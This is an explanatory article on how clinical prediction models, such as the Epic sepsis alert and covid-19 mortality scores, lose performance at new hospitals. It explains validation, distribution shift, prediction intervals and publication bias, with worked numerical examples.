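# What Performance Drops at New Hospitals Teach About Evaluating AI Systems

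## What validation measures and what distribution shift is

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's chance of having a condition or of a future event, from facts such as age, symptoms, blood pressure and laboratory results. Some are regression equations with a handful of terms, and others are neural networks that take a scan as input. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, report more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. Validation means comparing a model's predictions with what happened to patients. Models usually score worse at a new hospital than at the one that supplied their data, and few other uses of machine learning have such well-documented evidence of what happens when the data change.

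A sepsis alert will serve as the example. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. Common signs are fever, a fast heart rate, rapid breathing and confusion, and treatment works best when it starts early, according to WHO's *Sepsis* (2024). *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* estimates that there were 166 million cases and 21.4 million related deaths in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths worldwide. Many US hospitals run the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems. It produces a score from 0 to 100, the percent chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, as Karandeep Singh, one of its evaluators, explained in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Staff receive an alert when the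 score reaches a threshold, which was 6 at Michigan.

### The measures

Suppose an alert of this sort runs on 1,000 patients at hospital A, of whom 100 develop sepsis. It goes off for 250 patients, 70 of whom develop sepsis. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the alert goes off, here 70 of 100. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it does not go off, here 720 of 900. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 70 of 250. At hospital B, the alert has the same sensitivity and specificity, but only 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis.

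| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 70 | 14 |
| False alarms | 180 | 196 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 28% | 7% |

A nurse at hospital A answers between three and four alerts for every real case. At hospital B the figure is fifteen.

All three measures depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, and the right balance is a medical question. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ovarian surgery, where choosing to operate at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive. By the same reasoning, a sepsis threshold of 6 means accepting up to about sixteen, if a score of 6 corresponds to a 6% risk.

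Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not, regardless of the threshold. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random case scores higher than a random non-case. If two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 5, 2 and 1, the case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a case and a non-case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Medical papers often call this measure the c-statistic, which is the same number for yes-or-no outcomes.

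Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If 200 patients each receive a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 should develop sepsis; if only 10 do, the model overstates the risk at that level by a factor of two. A model can discriminate well but be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below any sensible threshold for surgery.

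### Kinds of validation

A model's score on the patients used to build it is usually too high, because a flexible model also fits accidents of that sample. Internal validation addresses this by testing on data from the same source. The simplest method is a held-out test set, which developers set aside from the development data (the data for building the model) before training. In cross-validation, they divide the data into, say, ten groups, build the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every group. In bootstrapping, they rebuild the model on many random resamples of the data and measure how far each rebuilt model's score on its own resample exceeds its score on the original data. They then subtract the average excess from the original model's score. Collins and colleagues call it a misnomer to describe the two parts of a random split as independent, as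 authors often do, because both parts come from the same source.

External validation means testing an unchanged model on data from another place, period or setting. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that the model must stay unchanged, because refitting it to the new data answers a different question. Temporal validation tests the model in the same setting but in a different period. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports a temporal validation of a model for sepsis in intensive care, which was built on patients from 2008–2010 and used a risk threshold of 10%. Among 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than expected from its results in the earlier period.

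A geographic validation tests a model in another place. Its results can differ from those of a temporal validation, as *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* illustrates. The AUROC was 0.79 in a later period, 0.79 in the North East and 0.80 in London, but calibration varied more. The regional tests used versions of the model fitted without data from the region being tested. The odds of the outcome were about a third higher than predicted in the later period and more than half higher in London. The North East showed no average error, but the sample was small and the uncertainty wide.

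Local validation tests a model at the site where it will be used, so whether a validation is local depends on the purpose of the test. A study in Leiden of a model from Leuven is a geographic validation for everyone, but a local one only for the Leiden hospital that intends to adopt the model. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) argue that an external result has no fixed meaning until someone names the population the model will serve. Poor scores on unfamiliar patients may matter little to a hospital that never admits such patients, but they matter most to one that does. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) conclude more generally, in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, that a single external study covers only one place and time, and that nobody should call a model "validated" because of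 it.

### What a held-out score estimates

Let X stand for the inputs that the model receives and Y for the recorded outcome. Let P be their joint distribution in the development source, that is, how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs there. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each error, for instance 1 for a wrong alert decision and 0 for a right one. The expected loss of a finished model f is then

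R(P) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y),

with the sum running over all combinations of inputs and outcome. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the name risk for this quantity and empirical risk for the average loss over the training sample. Nobody can compute R(P) directly, because nobody has P itself, only patients drawn from it. A random held-out set supplies n such patients. Their average loss is an unbiased estimate of R(P), so long as no one has used them to train the model or to choose between versions of it. The error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of n: for a model that is wrong 10% of the time, the standard error is about one percentage point with 1,000 test patients and a tenth of a point with 100,000.

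The hospital that uses the model draws its patients from some other distribution, Q. The expected loss there differs from R(P) by

R(Q) − R(P) = Σ (Q(x, y) − P(x, y)) · ℓ(f(x), y).

The size of the test set does not appear in this expression, so a larger held-out set gives a more precise estimate of R(P) but does not change the gap. The gap is zero if P and Q are the same. If they differ, it is zero only when the differences cancel or fall on patients with the same average loss. Hospitals can also differ in many ways that do not change the joint distribution of X and Y, and those differences do not make the estimate less accurate.

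A small case shows how the gap arises. Suppose an alert is wrong for 5% of surgical patients and 20% of medical patients, at every hospital. Where four in five patients are surgical, the overall error rate is 8%. Where three in ten are, it is 15.5%. Neither the model nor the risk of any given patient has changed, and a held-out set from the first hospital would have given 8% correctly, for the first hospital. (The AUROC is an average over pairs of patients, so P and Q enter it through the inputs of cases and of non-cases, but the argument is the same.)

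Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) write in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that the assumption that a development test set represents later clinical data often fails in practice. They add that if the clinical distribution Q can differ without limit from the development distribution P, performance can be arbitrarily poor, and no amount of learning from P helps. What we can usefully say about a new hospital therefore depends on which parts of the distribution have changed.

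### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in development and that in use. Two ways of splitting the joint distribution help to sort such differences:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y).

The first product is the mix of patients, P(X), times the risk of the outcome for each kind of patient, P(Y | X). The second is the frequency of the outcome, P(Y), times the distribution of patient characteristics among those with and without it, P(X | Y).

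**Covariate shift** is the machine-learning term for a change in the inputs, where P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. In an ovarian cancer study described by Van Calster and colleagues (2023), the average age of patients at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56, although all the centres followed the same protocol. The spread of patient characteristics also matters. When patients are more alike, their predicted risks are closer together and the AUROC falls, even if every prediction is right. The direction of transfer can matter too. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that models from academic hospitals carried over to community hospitals, but models from community hospitals did not carry over to academic ones. A plausible reason is that academic hospitals see most of the kinds of patients that community hospitals see, as well as others.

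**A change in outcome frequency** is called label shift or, in medical writing, prevalence shift. P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same, as between hospitals A and B above. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same because they depend on the scores within cases and within non-cases, not on how common cases are. Positive predictive value and calibration change. By Bayes' rule, a patient whose signs mean a 20% risk at hospital A, where 10% develop sepsis, has a risk of only about 4% at hospital B, where 2% do. P(Y | X) therefore changes too, so a shift that affects only one factor of P(Y)P(X | Y) affects both factors of P(X)P(Y | X). In practice, outcome frequency seldom changes alone. In the ovarian study, 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere, but the models' c-statistics were also higher at the oncology centres. A change in frequency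 alone would not have raised them, so the tumours or the women probably differed in other ways too.

**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, where P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that covid-19 had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the same temperature chart no longer indicated the same risk. New treatments can have a similar effect. Statins, for example, lower the risk for patients with a given set of characteristics, so older cardiovascular models predict too many events.

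The pandemic also shows how hard it is to assign a real event to one kind of shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the weeks before and after each health system's first covid-19 case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, while the share who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Singh gave two possible reasons in the version of the same announcement published by IHPI, the university's health policy institute. One was that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. This would be a change in the inputs and might well have justified more alerts. The other was that a given score no longer indicated the same risk of sepsis. Alert counts cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not show which patients had sepsis.

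**Inputs or outcomes can be measured or recorded differently**, even if the patients are identical. Castro and colleagues represent this by adding a variable for the patient's true anatomy, which the scan measures imperfectly. A new scanner changes the scan but not the anatomy. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators first reweight the data to correct for a different mix of patients, but this barely helps. They then find that the two hospitals use different monitors, and the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

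Clinical data also depend on who records them. Van Calster and colleagues report that the share of ovarian patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from 0 to about 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted. Decisions about which tests to order affect the data too. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term clinical presence shift for changes in when staff record information and what they record, while the patients stay the same. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, the researchers' monitoring detected shifts at one hospital when the number of tests for two blood markers changed. It detected no shift when two other hospitals replaced their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, with a more sensitive one.

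Sepsis is not defined or recorded consistently. The 1992 definition required an infection together with signs of inflammation throughout the body. The 2016 definition, which *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* adopts, requires life-threatening organ dysfunction. A patient with an infection, a fever and normal organ function could count as a case under the first definition but not the second. No single test confirms sepsis, and *Sepsis Definitions* describes professional bodies that accepted the new wording but not the bedside criteria that went with it. Payment also influences how often sepsis is recorded. Finlayson and colleagues cite a measurable rise in recorded cases where hospitals received different reimbursement for sepsis.

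The four kinds overlap, and Butler and colleagues judge that in healthcare several parts of the distribution change together more often than not.

### Why hospitals form a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, circumstances rather than an investigator set up the comparison. Hospitals provide one because the same model, with the same coefficients and often the same threshold, runs at many sites whose patients, equipment and practices differ for reasons unrelated to the model. The ovarian study covered 17 centres in seven countries. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a validation that tested a single model of covid-19 deaths on 24 cohorts in 16 countries. Hospitals also record patients' outcomes for care or billing, so researchers can score the predictions afterwards. Scoring is easier for deaths than for diagnoses from images because, as Castro and colleagues note, data from routine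 use lack the expert labels that a test needs.

However, patients and equipment were not randomly assigned to these hospitals, so researchers cannot tell from a lower score at one site what caused it. Collins and colleagues also suspect that mostly favourable external validations get published. And once staff act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes that researchers would use to judge it. If an alert prompts early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record.

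## How much performance to expect to lose at a new hospital

A hospital choosing a model usually starts with the AUROC that the developers measured on their own patients. Two kinds of study can help it estimate how well the model will perform on its own patients. Some reviews compare many models' scores on their developers' patients with their scores elsewhere, which gives the usual loss for models of that type. Other studies test a single model at many sites and measure how much its performance varies between them.

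### Losses across many models

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies, published before mid-December 2023, that used machine learning to predict the deterioration of intensive-care patients from routine records. Deterioration meant an event such as death, sepsis or kidney injury within seven days of the prediction. Only 84 studies (14.7%) had a geographic validation, and the review did not count temporal validations.

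Of the 84 studies, 82 reported an AUROC. On average it was 0.037 lower in the outside data than in internal validation, with a 95% credible interval from 0.027 to 0.052. (A credible interval is the range that contains the average with 95% probability, given the statistical model and the data.) The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The largest loss was 0.391 and the largest gain was 0.140. Models that predicted death lost about as much as models that predicted other events.

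Nearly half of the cases lost more than 0.05, so the median loss was just under 0.05. The average loss was somewhat smaller, at 0.037, probably because it was calculated with a method that gives more weight to precise results and discounts extreme values. For a hospital looking at an ordinary published model, the median is the more natural starting point. Going by these shares, a model with a reported AUROC of 0.85 has about an even chance of scoring below 0.80 at a new hospital, and about one chance in eighteen of scoring above 0.90. A fall from 0.85 to 0.80 means that the model ranks a case below a non-case in 20 of every 100 pairs instead of 15, a third more errors.

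An older review of radiology found losses of similar size. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covered 86 algorithms for reading scans, from papers published between 2015 and April 2021. On outside data, 70 (81%) did worse, 42 (49%) lost at least 0.05, and 21 (24%) lost at least 0.10. The review could not calculate an average loss because the papers used different performance measures. It also found no study characteristic associated with a larger or smaller loss, so a hospital could not have used it to pick out the algorithms that would keep their performance. These algorithms are now more than five years old, so their results are not a forecast for current image models.

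There is little newer evidence from radiology. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found only six eligible studies of CT and MRI models from 2022 to mid-2025, with a median AUROC loss of about 0.03. One of the six models detects neck fractures. On an older group of injured patients, its sensitivity was almost unchanged (86%, against 85% before), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Among 100 patients without a fracture, that means 30 false alarms instead of 6, although the test included only 50 such patients. In intensive care, a 2025 review, *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, reports a larger typical loss than Rockenschaub and colleagues do. AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1, especially for models built on one centre's patients.

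### One model at many sites

The same model's performance can vary from place to place, and an average across models hides how much. For example, the covid-19 validation mentioned earlier, *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (De Jong, Rousset and colleagues, 2022), used the records of 46,914 hospital patients in 18 countries to test eight models and scores that predict death. One of them, the Wang clinical model from China, uses only age, a history of high blood pressure and a history of heart disease. The researchers could test it in 24 groups of patients, each from a single hospital, cohort or country.

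The Wang model had an AUROC of 0.88 in its development data. Its average in the 24 groups was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.80. The 95% prediction interval, the range within which performance at one new site is expected to fall, was much wider, from 0.63 to 0.87. A hospital that knew only the average couldn't tell that the model might work there almost as well as its developers reported, or might put 37 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order, too many for most doctors to want to rely on it.

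| Model | AUROC in development data | Sites in the later test | Average AUROC there | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu | 0.90 | 16 | 0.74 | 0.41 to 0.92 |
| Xie | 0.89 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.86 |
| Wang clinical | 0.88 | 24 | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| 4C Mortality Score | 0.79 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

A hospital that ranked these four models by development score would have put them in exactly the wrong order. The 4C Mortality Score had the lowest development score but the highest average elsewhere. Its developers used patients from 260 British hospitals, so its development score already reflected a wide range of places, which may be why it still performed well at new sites. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers could test each model only at sites whose records contained its inputs, and only six sites had the inputs for the 4C score.

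The spread can be just as wide when the average loss is small. De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, studied a model that predicts how well patients recover after a burst aneurysm causes bleeding around the brain. Using data on 11,931 patients from 14 trials and registries, they rebuilt the model 14 times, each time leaving out one cohort and testing the model on it. The average AUROC was 0.74, only 0.03 below the 0.77 from internal validation. But the results for single cohorts ranged from 0.52, hardly better than guessing, to 0.84. A research team with access to only one cohort could therefore have concluded that the model was useless or that it did better than in internal validation, depending on the cohort.

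Chance cannot explain that contrast, since the confidence interval was 0.45 to 0.59 in the worst cohort and 0.82 to 0.86 in the best. Chance does explain some of the variation among the smaller cohorts, one of which had 60 patients. The cohorts were unusual, since nine of the 14 came from clinical trials with strict entry rules. Staff at one trial turned away about 90% of the patients they screened. Ordinary hospitals may therefore differ less than these cohorts did.

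Average calibration can be misleading, because overestimates at some sites cancel underestimates at others. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, which its developers tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average, the number of clots it predicted was within 2% of the number that doctors found. But the prediction interval for a new site ran from 0.38 to 2.72 times the true number, so a hospital could find that the model predicted fewer than half of the actual cases, or more than twice as many. The Wang model had a similar range. Across the 24 groups, deaths were on average 65% of the number predicted, but the prediction interval ran from 23% to 189%.

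### How to calculate a prediction interval

The usual method is a random-effects meta-analysis, which Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017) set out in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*. It assumes that a model has a true performance at each site, and that these true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The result that researchers observe at a site differs from the true value by chance, and differs more when the site has few patients. From the observed results, the analysis estimates the mean, its standard error (SE) and τ. With k sites, the approximate 95% prediction interval is

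μ ± t · √(τ² + SE²),

where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. The standard error reflects uncertainty about the average, and τ reflects real differences between sites. A confidence interval for the average does not include the τ² term, so it is narrower.

Suppose researchers have tested a model at 24 sites. The mean AUROC is 0.77, the standard deviation between sites is 0.05, and the standard error of the mean is 0.01. (These numbers are invented.)

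1. The two variances add up to 0.05² + 0.01² = 0.0026.
2. The square root is 0.051.
3. With 22 degrees of freedom, t is 2.07, and 2.07 × 0.051 = 0.106.
4. The interval is 0.77 ± 0.106, or about 0.66 to 0.88.

The confidence interval for the average is only about 0.75 to 0.79. A hospital can also use the same quantities to find the chance of an unacceptable result. If it needs an AUROC of at least 0.70, that threshold is 0.07 below the mean, or 1.37 times 0.051. Under the t-distribution, the chance of falling below it is about 9%.

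Testing at more sites makes the average more precise, but performance still varies as much from site to site. With 96 sites instead of 24, the standard error would fall to about 0.005 and the confidence interval would narrow to 0.76 to 0.78. The prediction interval would hardly change, at 0.67 to 0.87. Riley and colleagues found the same pattern when they examined QRISK2, a British model of cardiovascular risk, in 364 general practices. The confidence interval for its average AUROC was 0.826 to 0.833, while the prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88. With very few sites, the prediction interval is wide because τ and the mean are uncertain. Five sites with the same mean and τ would give about 0.60 to 0.94.

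Snell and colleagues recommend calculating the interval on the logit scale, which replaces an AUROC of A with log(A/(1 − A)), and then converting its ends back. In their simulations, true AUROCs often had a skewed distribution across sites, especially where predictor effects varied a lot. The distribution is closer to normal on the logit scale. In the invented example, this method gives an interval of about 0.65 to 0.86, slightly lower at both ends than without the transformation. It also prevents impossible values above 1. De Jong and colleagues used this scale, which is why the interval for the Wang model extends further below the average than above it.

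Many papers report a different statistic, I², which is the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between sites rather than from chance. It was 92% for the brain-haemorrhage model and 81% for QRISK2. But I² does not give the size of the differences. If every site has very many patients, chance variation almost disappears and I² approaches 100%, even if the sites differ too little to matter to doctors. The prediction interval is in units of AUROC, so a hospital can compare it with the performance it needs.

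A prediction interval applies to a new site that resembles those in the analysis, so an interval from 24 large city hospitals may not hold for a rural clinic. It is also less reliable when it comes from few sites. A 95% interval is meant to cover 95% of true values on average over many meta-analyses, though any single interval may cover far more or far less. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of meta-analyses to measure this coverage in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. With large differences between studies, the standard formula came close to 95% on average from about 15 studies. In one scenario with seven studies, it averaged only 80 to 90%. The interval for the 4C score, from six sites, therefore deserves less trust than the interval for the Wang model. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects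 meta-analyses* recommends also publishing a confidence interval for τ, since the prediction interval does not show how uncertain the estimate of τ is.

*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026), a recent review, pooled 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a confidence interval from 0.887 to 0.933 and a prediction interval from 0.660 to 0.983. The formula above reproduces the prediction interval. On the logit scale, the mean is 2.35, τ is 0.82 and the standard error is about 0.14, so the interval is roughly 2.35 ± 1.69, which converts back to 0.66 to 0.98. Lee and colleagues centre their argument on prediction intervals and therefore decline to treat 0.913 as a general estimate of how well sepsis prediction works.

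Unlike the interval for the Wang model, this one mixes differences between models with differences between hospitals, because the 34 studies tested different models, with different definitions of sepsis and different lead times. Of those studies, 25 reported only development or internal validation, so the interval mostly describes how sepsis models score at the hospitals where they were developed. Scores at new hospitals would probably be lower. The studies differ so much that models predicting sepsis more than four hours ahead had a higher average AUROC (0.926) than models with less lead time (0.894), although earlier prediction ought to be harder. Lee and colleagues do not conclude that longer lead times are better, because the two prediction intervals overlap.

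### Biases in the published record

These estimates cover only models that someone chose to test and results that someone chose to publish. In intensive care, only 32 of 134 new studies in 2022 included an outside test, up from 2 of 28 in 2018. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of models for patients with sepsis, found external validation in 27 of 75 studies and prospective evidence in only three. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that the tested models may perform better at new hospitals than untested ones would, because their developers aimed for this from the start. If so, the average loss of 0.037 is too low an estimate for an untested model. It may also be too low for commercial products, since Rockenschaub and colleagues cite an independent test in which the Epic Sepsis Model did much worse than expected.

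The outside data also come from very few places. Of the 84 intensive-care studies with an outside test, 70 used one or both of two public US datasets: MIMIC, which comes from a single hospital, and eICU, which covers many. In 36 studies these were the only data. A model that moves from one American intensive-care unit to another probably faces a smaller change than one that moves to Germany or Korea, so the published losses are likely to be too small, and their spread too narrow, for hospitals outside the United States. Many of the 84 studies also measure the same move between the same two datasets, but the analysis by Rockenschaub and colleagues treats them as separate evidence, so its credible interval of 0.027 to 0.052 is probably too narrow as well.

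Lee and colleagues checked for this kind of overlap in their review by keeping only one study per public dataset, which left 22 studies. The average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.913 to 0.923, and the prediction interval remained almost as wide. This suggests that overlap had little effect on the average score of sepsis models, but the check did not measure how much performance a model loses at a new hospital.

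If mostly favourable validations get published, as Collins and colleagues suspect, losses will again look too small. Van Calster and colleagues argue that journals make this worse when they require one external validation for every new model, because developers can then report whichever setting gave a good result. The direct evidence on publication bias is weak. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious bias, but they did not assess the quality of the studies. Lee and colleagues ran a statistical test for missing unfavourable results and found no clear sign of any (P = 0.17), but only nine studies had the data the test needs, so it could easily have missed a real bias.

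The Xie model shows how misleading a first external result can be. Its AUROC was 0.89 in the development data and 0.98 in the first external validation, which its developers published. When de Jong and colleagues tested it at nine sites, its AUROC averaged 0.75. Selective reporting, luck or an unusually easy group of patients could each produce this pattern. According to a summary of the radiology review by Yu and colleagues, caution is warranted whenever a model does better on external data than on internal data, since the external data may be unrepresentative or may have leaked into training.

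Another bias comes from the choice of measure. Nearly all the intensive-care studies reported AUROC, but only 45 of the 84 reported positive predictive value. Riley and colleagues cite an older review of 78 external validations, in which 68% did not report calibration. Van Calster and colleagues observe that calibration usually varies more than discrimination between places and over time, so a record made up of AUROCs will understate how much worse a model's decisions become. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe a 2019 competition to predict sepsis in which the entries' AUROCs fell only mildly at a new hospital. The organisers also scored usefulness, giving credit for predictions between 12 hours before the onset of sepsis and 3 hours after it. By that measure, using the models at the new hospital was worse than making no predictions.

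Some biases exaggerate the effect of changing hospitals. Where a study compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one with the best internal score. The best of several scores is partly due to luck, so some of the later fall would have occurred even with new patients at the original hospital. A buyer who has only the published score should still subtract the whole fall. The choice of outside patients can have a similar effect. In a test of 104 cardiovascular models on trial data, about a third of the fall in AUROC occurred because the trial patients were more alike. Small test sets exaggerate the spread of results because chance alone produces some large losses and gains, and it probably contributed to the extremes of −0.391 and +0.140 in intensive care.

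No one has measured these biases well enough to correct for them exactly, but the ones that hide losses seem more serious for a hospital with an untested model, particularly outside the United States. If the developers of an intensive-care model report an AUROC of 0.85 and nobody has tested it elsewhere, a hospital can reasonably expect about 0.80 or a little less. A result of 0.75 would be disappointing but not unusual, since about a quarter of the radiology algorithms lost at least 0.10. Once researchers have tested the model at 15 or more comparable sites, the prediction interval from those tests is a better guide than these general figures. There is too little published data on calibration to give even a rough estimate of how much it worsens.

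## How to find out why a score changed

Suppose a hospital tests an intensive-care model with a reported AUROC of 0.85 and gets 0.80. If the model depends on patterns that do not hold at this hospital, retraining would help. If the hospital's patients are harder to tell apart by risk, no model could do much better. If the hospital's computers store a laboratory result in different units, the hospital only needs to correct the data feed.

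### Why AUROC falls when patients are more alike

At each of two hypothetical hospitals, 250 of 1,000 patients die. A model's predicted risks are exactly right at both. At hospital C, half of the patients have a 5% risk of death and half have a 45% risk. At hospital D, the two risks are 20% and 30%.

| | Hospital C | Hospital D |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the lower-risk half | 25 | 100 |
| Deaths in the higher-risk half | 225 | 150 |
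| Pairs ranked correctly | 57% | 32% |
| Pairs with equal risks | 39% | 49% |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.57 |

In the AUROC, a pair of patients with equal risks counts as half a correctly ranked pair. The model is perfectly calibrated at both hospitals, and no other model with the same inputs could rank the patients at hospital D better. If every patient there had a 25% risk, the AUROC would be 0.5.

The calculation uses only the predicted risks, so a hospital can do it before it knows any outcomes. If patient i has predicted risk pᵢ, the expected AUROC is

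Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) · sᵢⱼ / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ),

where the sums run over all ordered pairs of different patients, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if pᵢ is larger than pⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The factor pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) is the chance that patient i has the outcome and patient j does not. Statisticians call the result the model-based c-statistic. It is the score the model would get in these patients if all its predictions were right.

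The model-based score splits a drop into two parts. The difference between the development score and the model-based score reflects case mix, and the difference between the model-based score and the actual external score reflects errors in the model.

### The 104 cardiovascular models

Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, made this split for 104 published models of heart disease, which they tested on patients from clinical trials in 158 pairings of a model with a trial. The median c-statistic was 0.76 in development and 0.64 in the trials. The median model-based c-statistic was 0.68.

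So even perfectly valid models' scores would have fallen from about 0.76 to 0.68, because the trial patients were more alike. The remaining fall, from 0.68 to 0.64, came from the models. On these medians, case mix explains 0.08 of the 0.12 drop, or two thirds. Gulati and colleagues put the share at approximately half. Van Calster and colleagues put it at about one third, apparently because they read 0.68 as the models' actual score after an adjustment for case mix. By Gulati and colleagues' definition, that third is the part of the drop due to the models.

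The gap between "half" and "two thirds" shows that differences between medians are only approximate. The model with the median score in development may not have the median score in the trials, so subtracting one median from the other does not give the median loss. The medians also cover different sets of models, since 28 of the 104 had no published development score. Gulati and colleagues also calculated each model's loss as a share of its margin over guessing. The median of these losses was 49%. Calculated from the median scores instead, the margin fell from 0.26 to 0.14, a loss of 46%.

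The split between case mix and model error also varied with the kind of patient. Clinical experts, who did not know the models' development scores, judged how closely each trial's patients resembled those in the development data. In the 57 pairings without important differences, the model-based median was 0.69 and the actual median was 0.67. In the other 101, they were 0.68 and 0.62. The trial patients were about equally hard to rank in both groups, but the models' own errors lowered the median about three times as much in the less similar group. For acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies), almost all of the fall was due to case mix. The median fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and the model-based value was 0.71. The share of the drop due to case mix therefore differs between models. Trials also select their patients narrowly, so case mix probably explains less of the drop when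 a model moves between ordinary hospitals.

The models' median calibration slope was 0.64. A slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, and a lower slope means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. Gulati and colleagues then corrected the models in stages. Shifting all the risks up or down together reduced the average calibration error by a median of 56%. Correcting the spread as well brought the reduction to 93%, and re-estimating every coefficient added almost nothing. Most of the calibration error was therefore in the overall level and spread of the risks. But a low slope has at least two possible causes, and the slope alone does not distinguish them. The model may have overfitted its development data, or the predictors may have weaker effects in the new patients.

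### Check the definitions and the data first

Before any statistical adjustment, an investigator should check that each input and outcome means the same thing at both hospitals. This step usually takes the least work, and an error in it would distort all the later ones.

In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) exchanged models between the intensive-care units of a university hospital in Dresden and a Boston hospital whose records make up the public dataset MIMIC-IV. They first aligned the units of measurement, for example by converting glucose from millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre. They also capped ages in the Dresden data at 90 to match the Boston data, where the cap protects patients' privacy.

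Some differences remained after this preparation. One model input, the percentage of oxygen in the air a patient breathes, averaged 31% in Dresden and 55% in Boston, and it was missing for 1% of patients in Dresden but 46% in Boston. This is probably because Dresden recorded 21%, the oxygen content of room air, for patients who were not on a ventilator. Models trained in Boston associated lower values with a higher risk of death, while models trained in Dresden associated them with a lower risk. A Boston model would therefore have treated a low value as a sign of higher risk, when in Dresden it often meant only that the patient was breathing unaided.

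Comparing averages would have revealed the oxygen problem but not the one with albumin, a blood protein whose distribution was similar in the two datasets. Models trained in Boston predicted lower mortality when albumin was higher, which is consistent with the medical literature, but models trained in Dresden predicted higher mortality. Bohlen and colleagues found this by plotting how the predicted risk changed with each input. A hospital can make such a plot for an imported model without the developers' data, and its doctors can then judge whether the curve makes sense for their patients.

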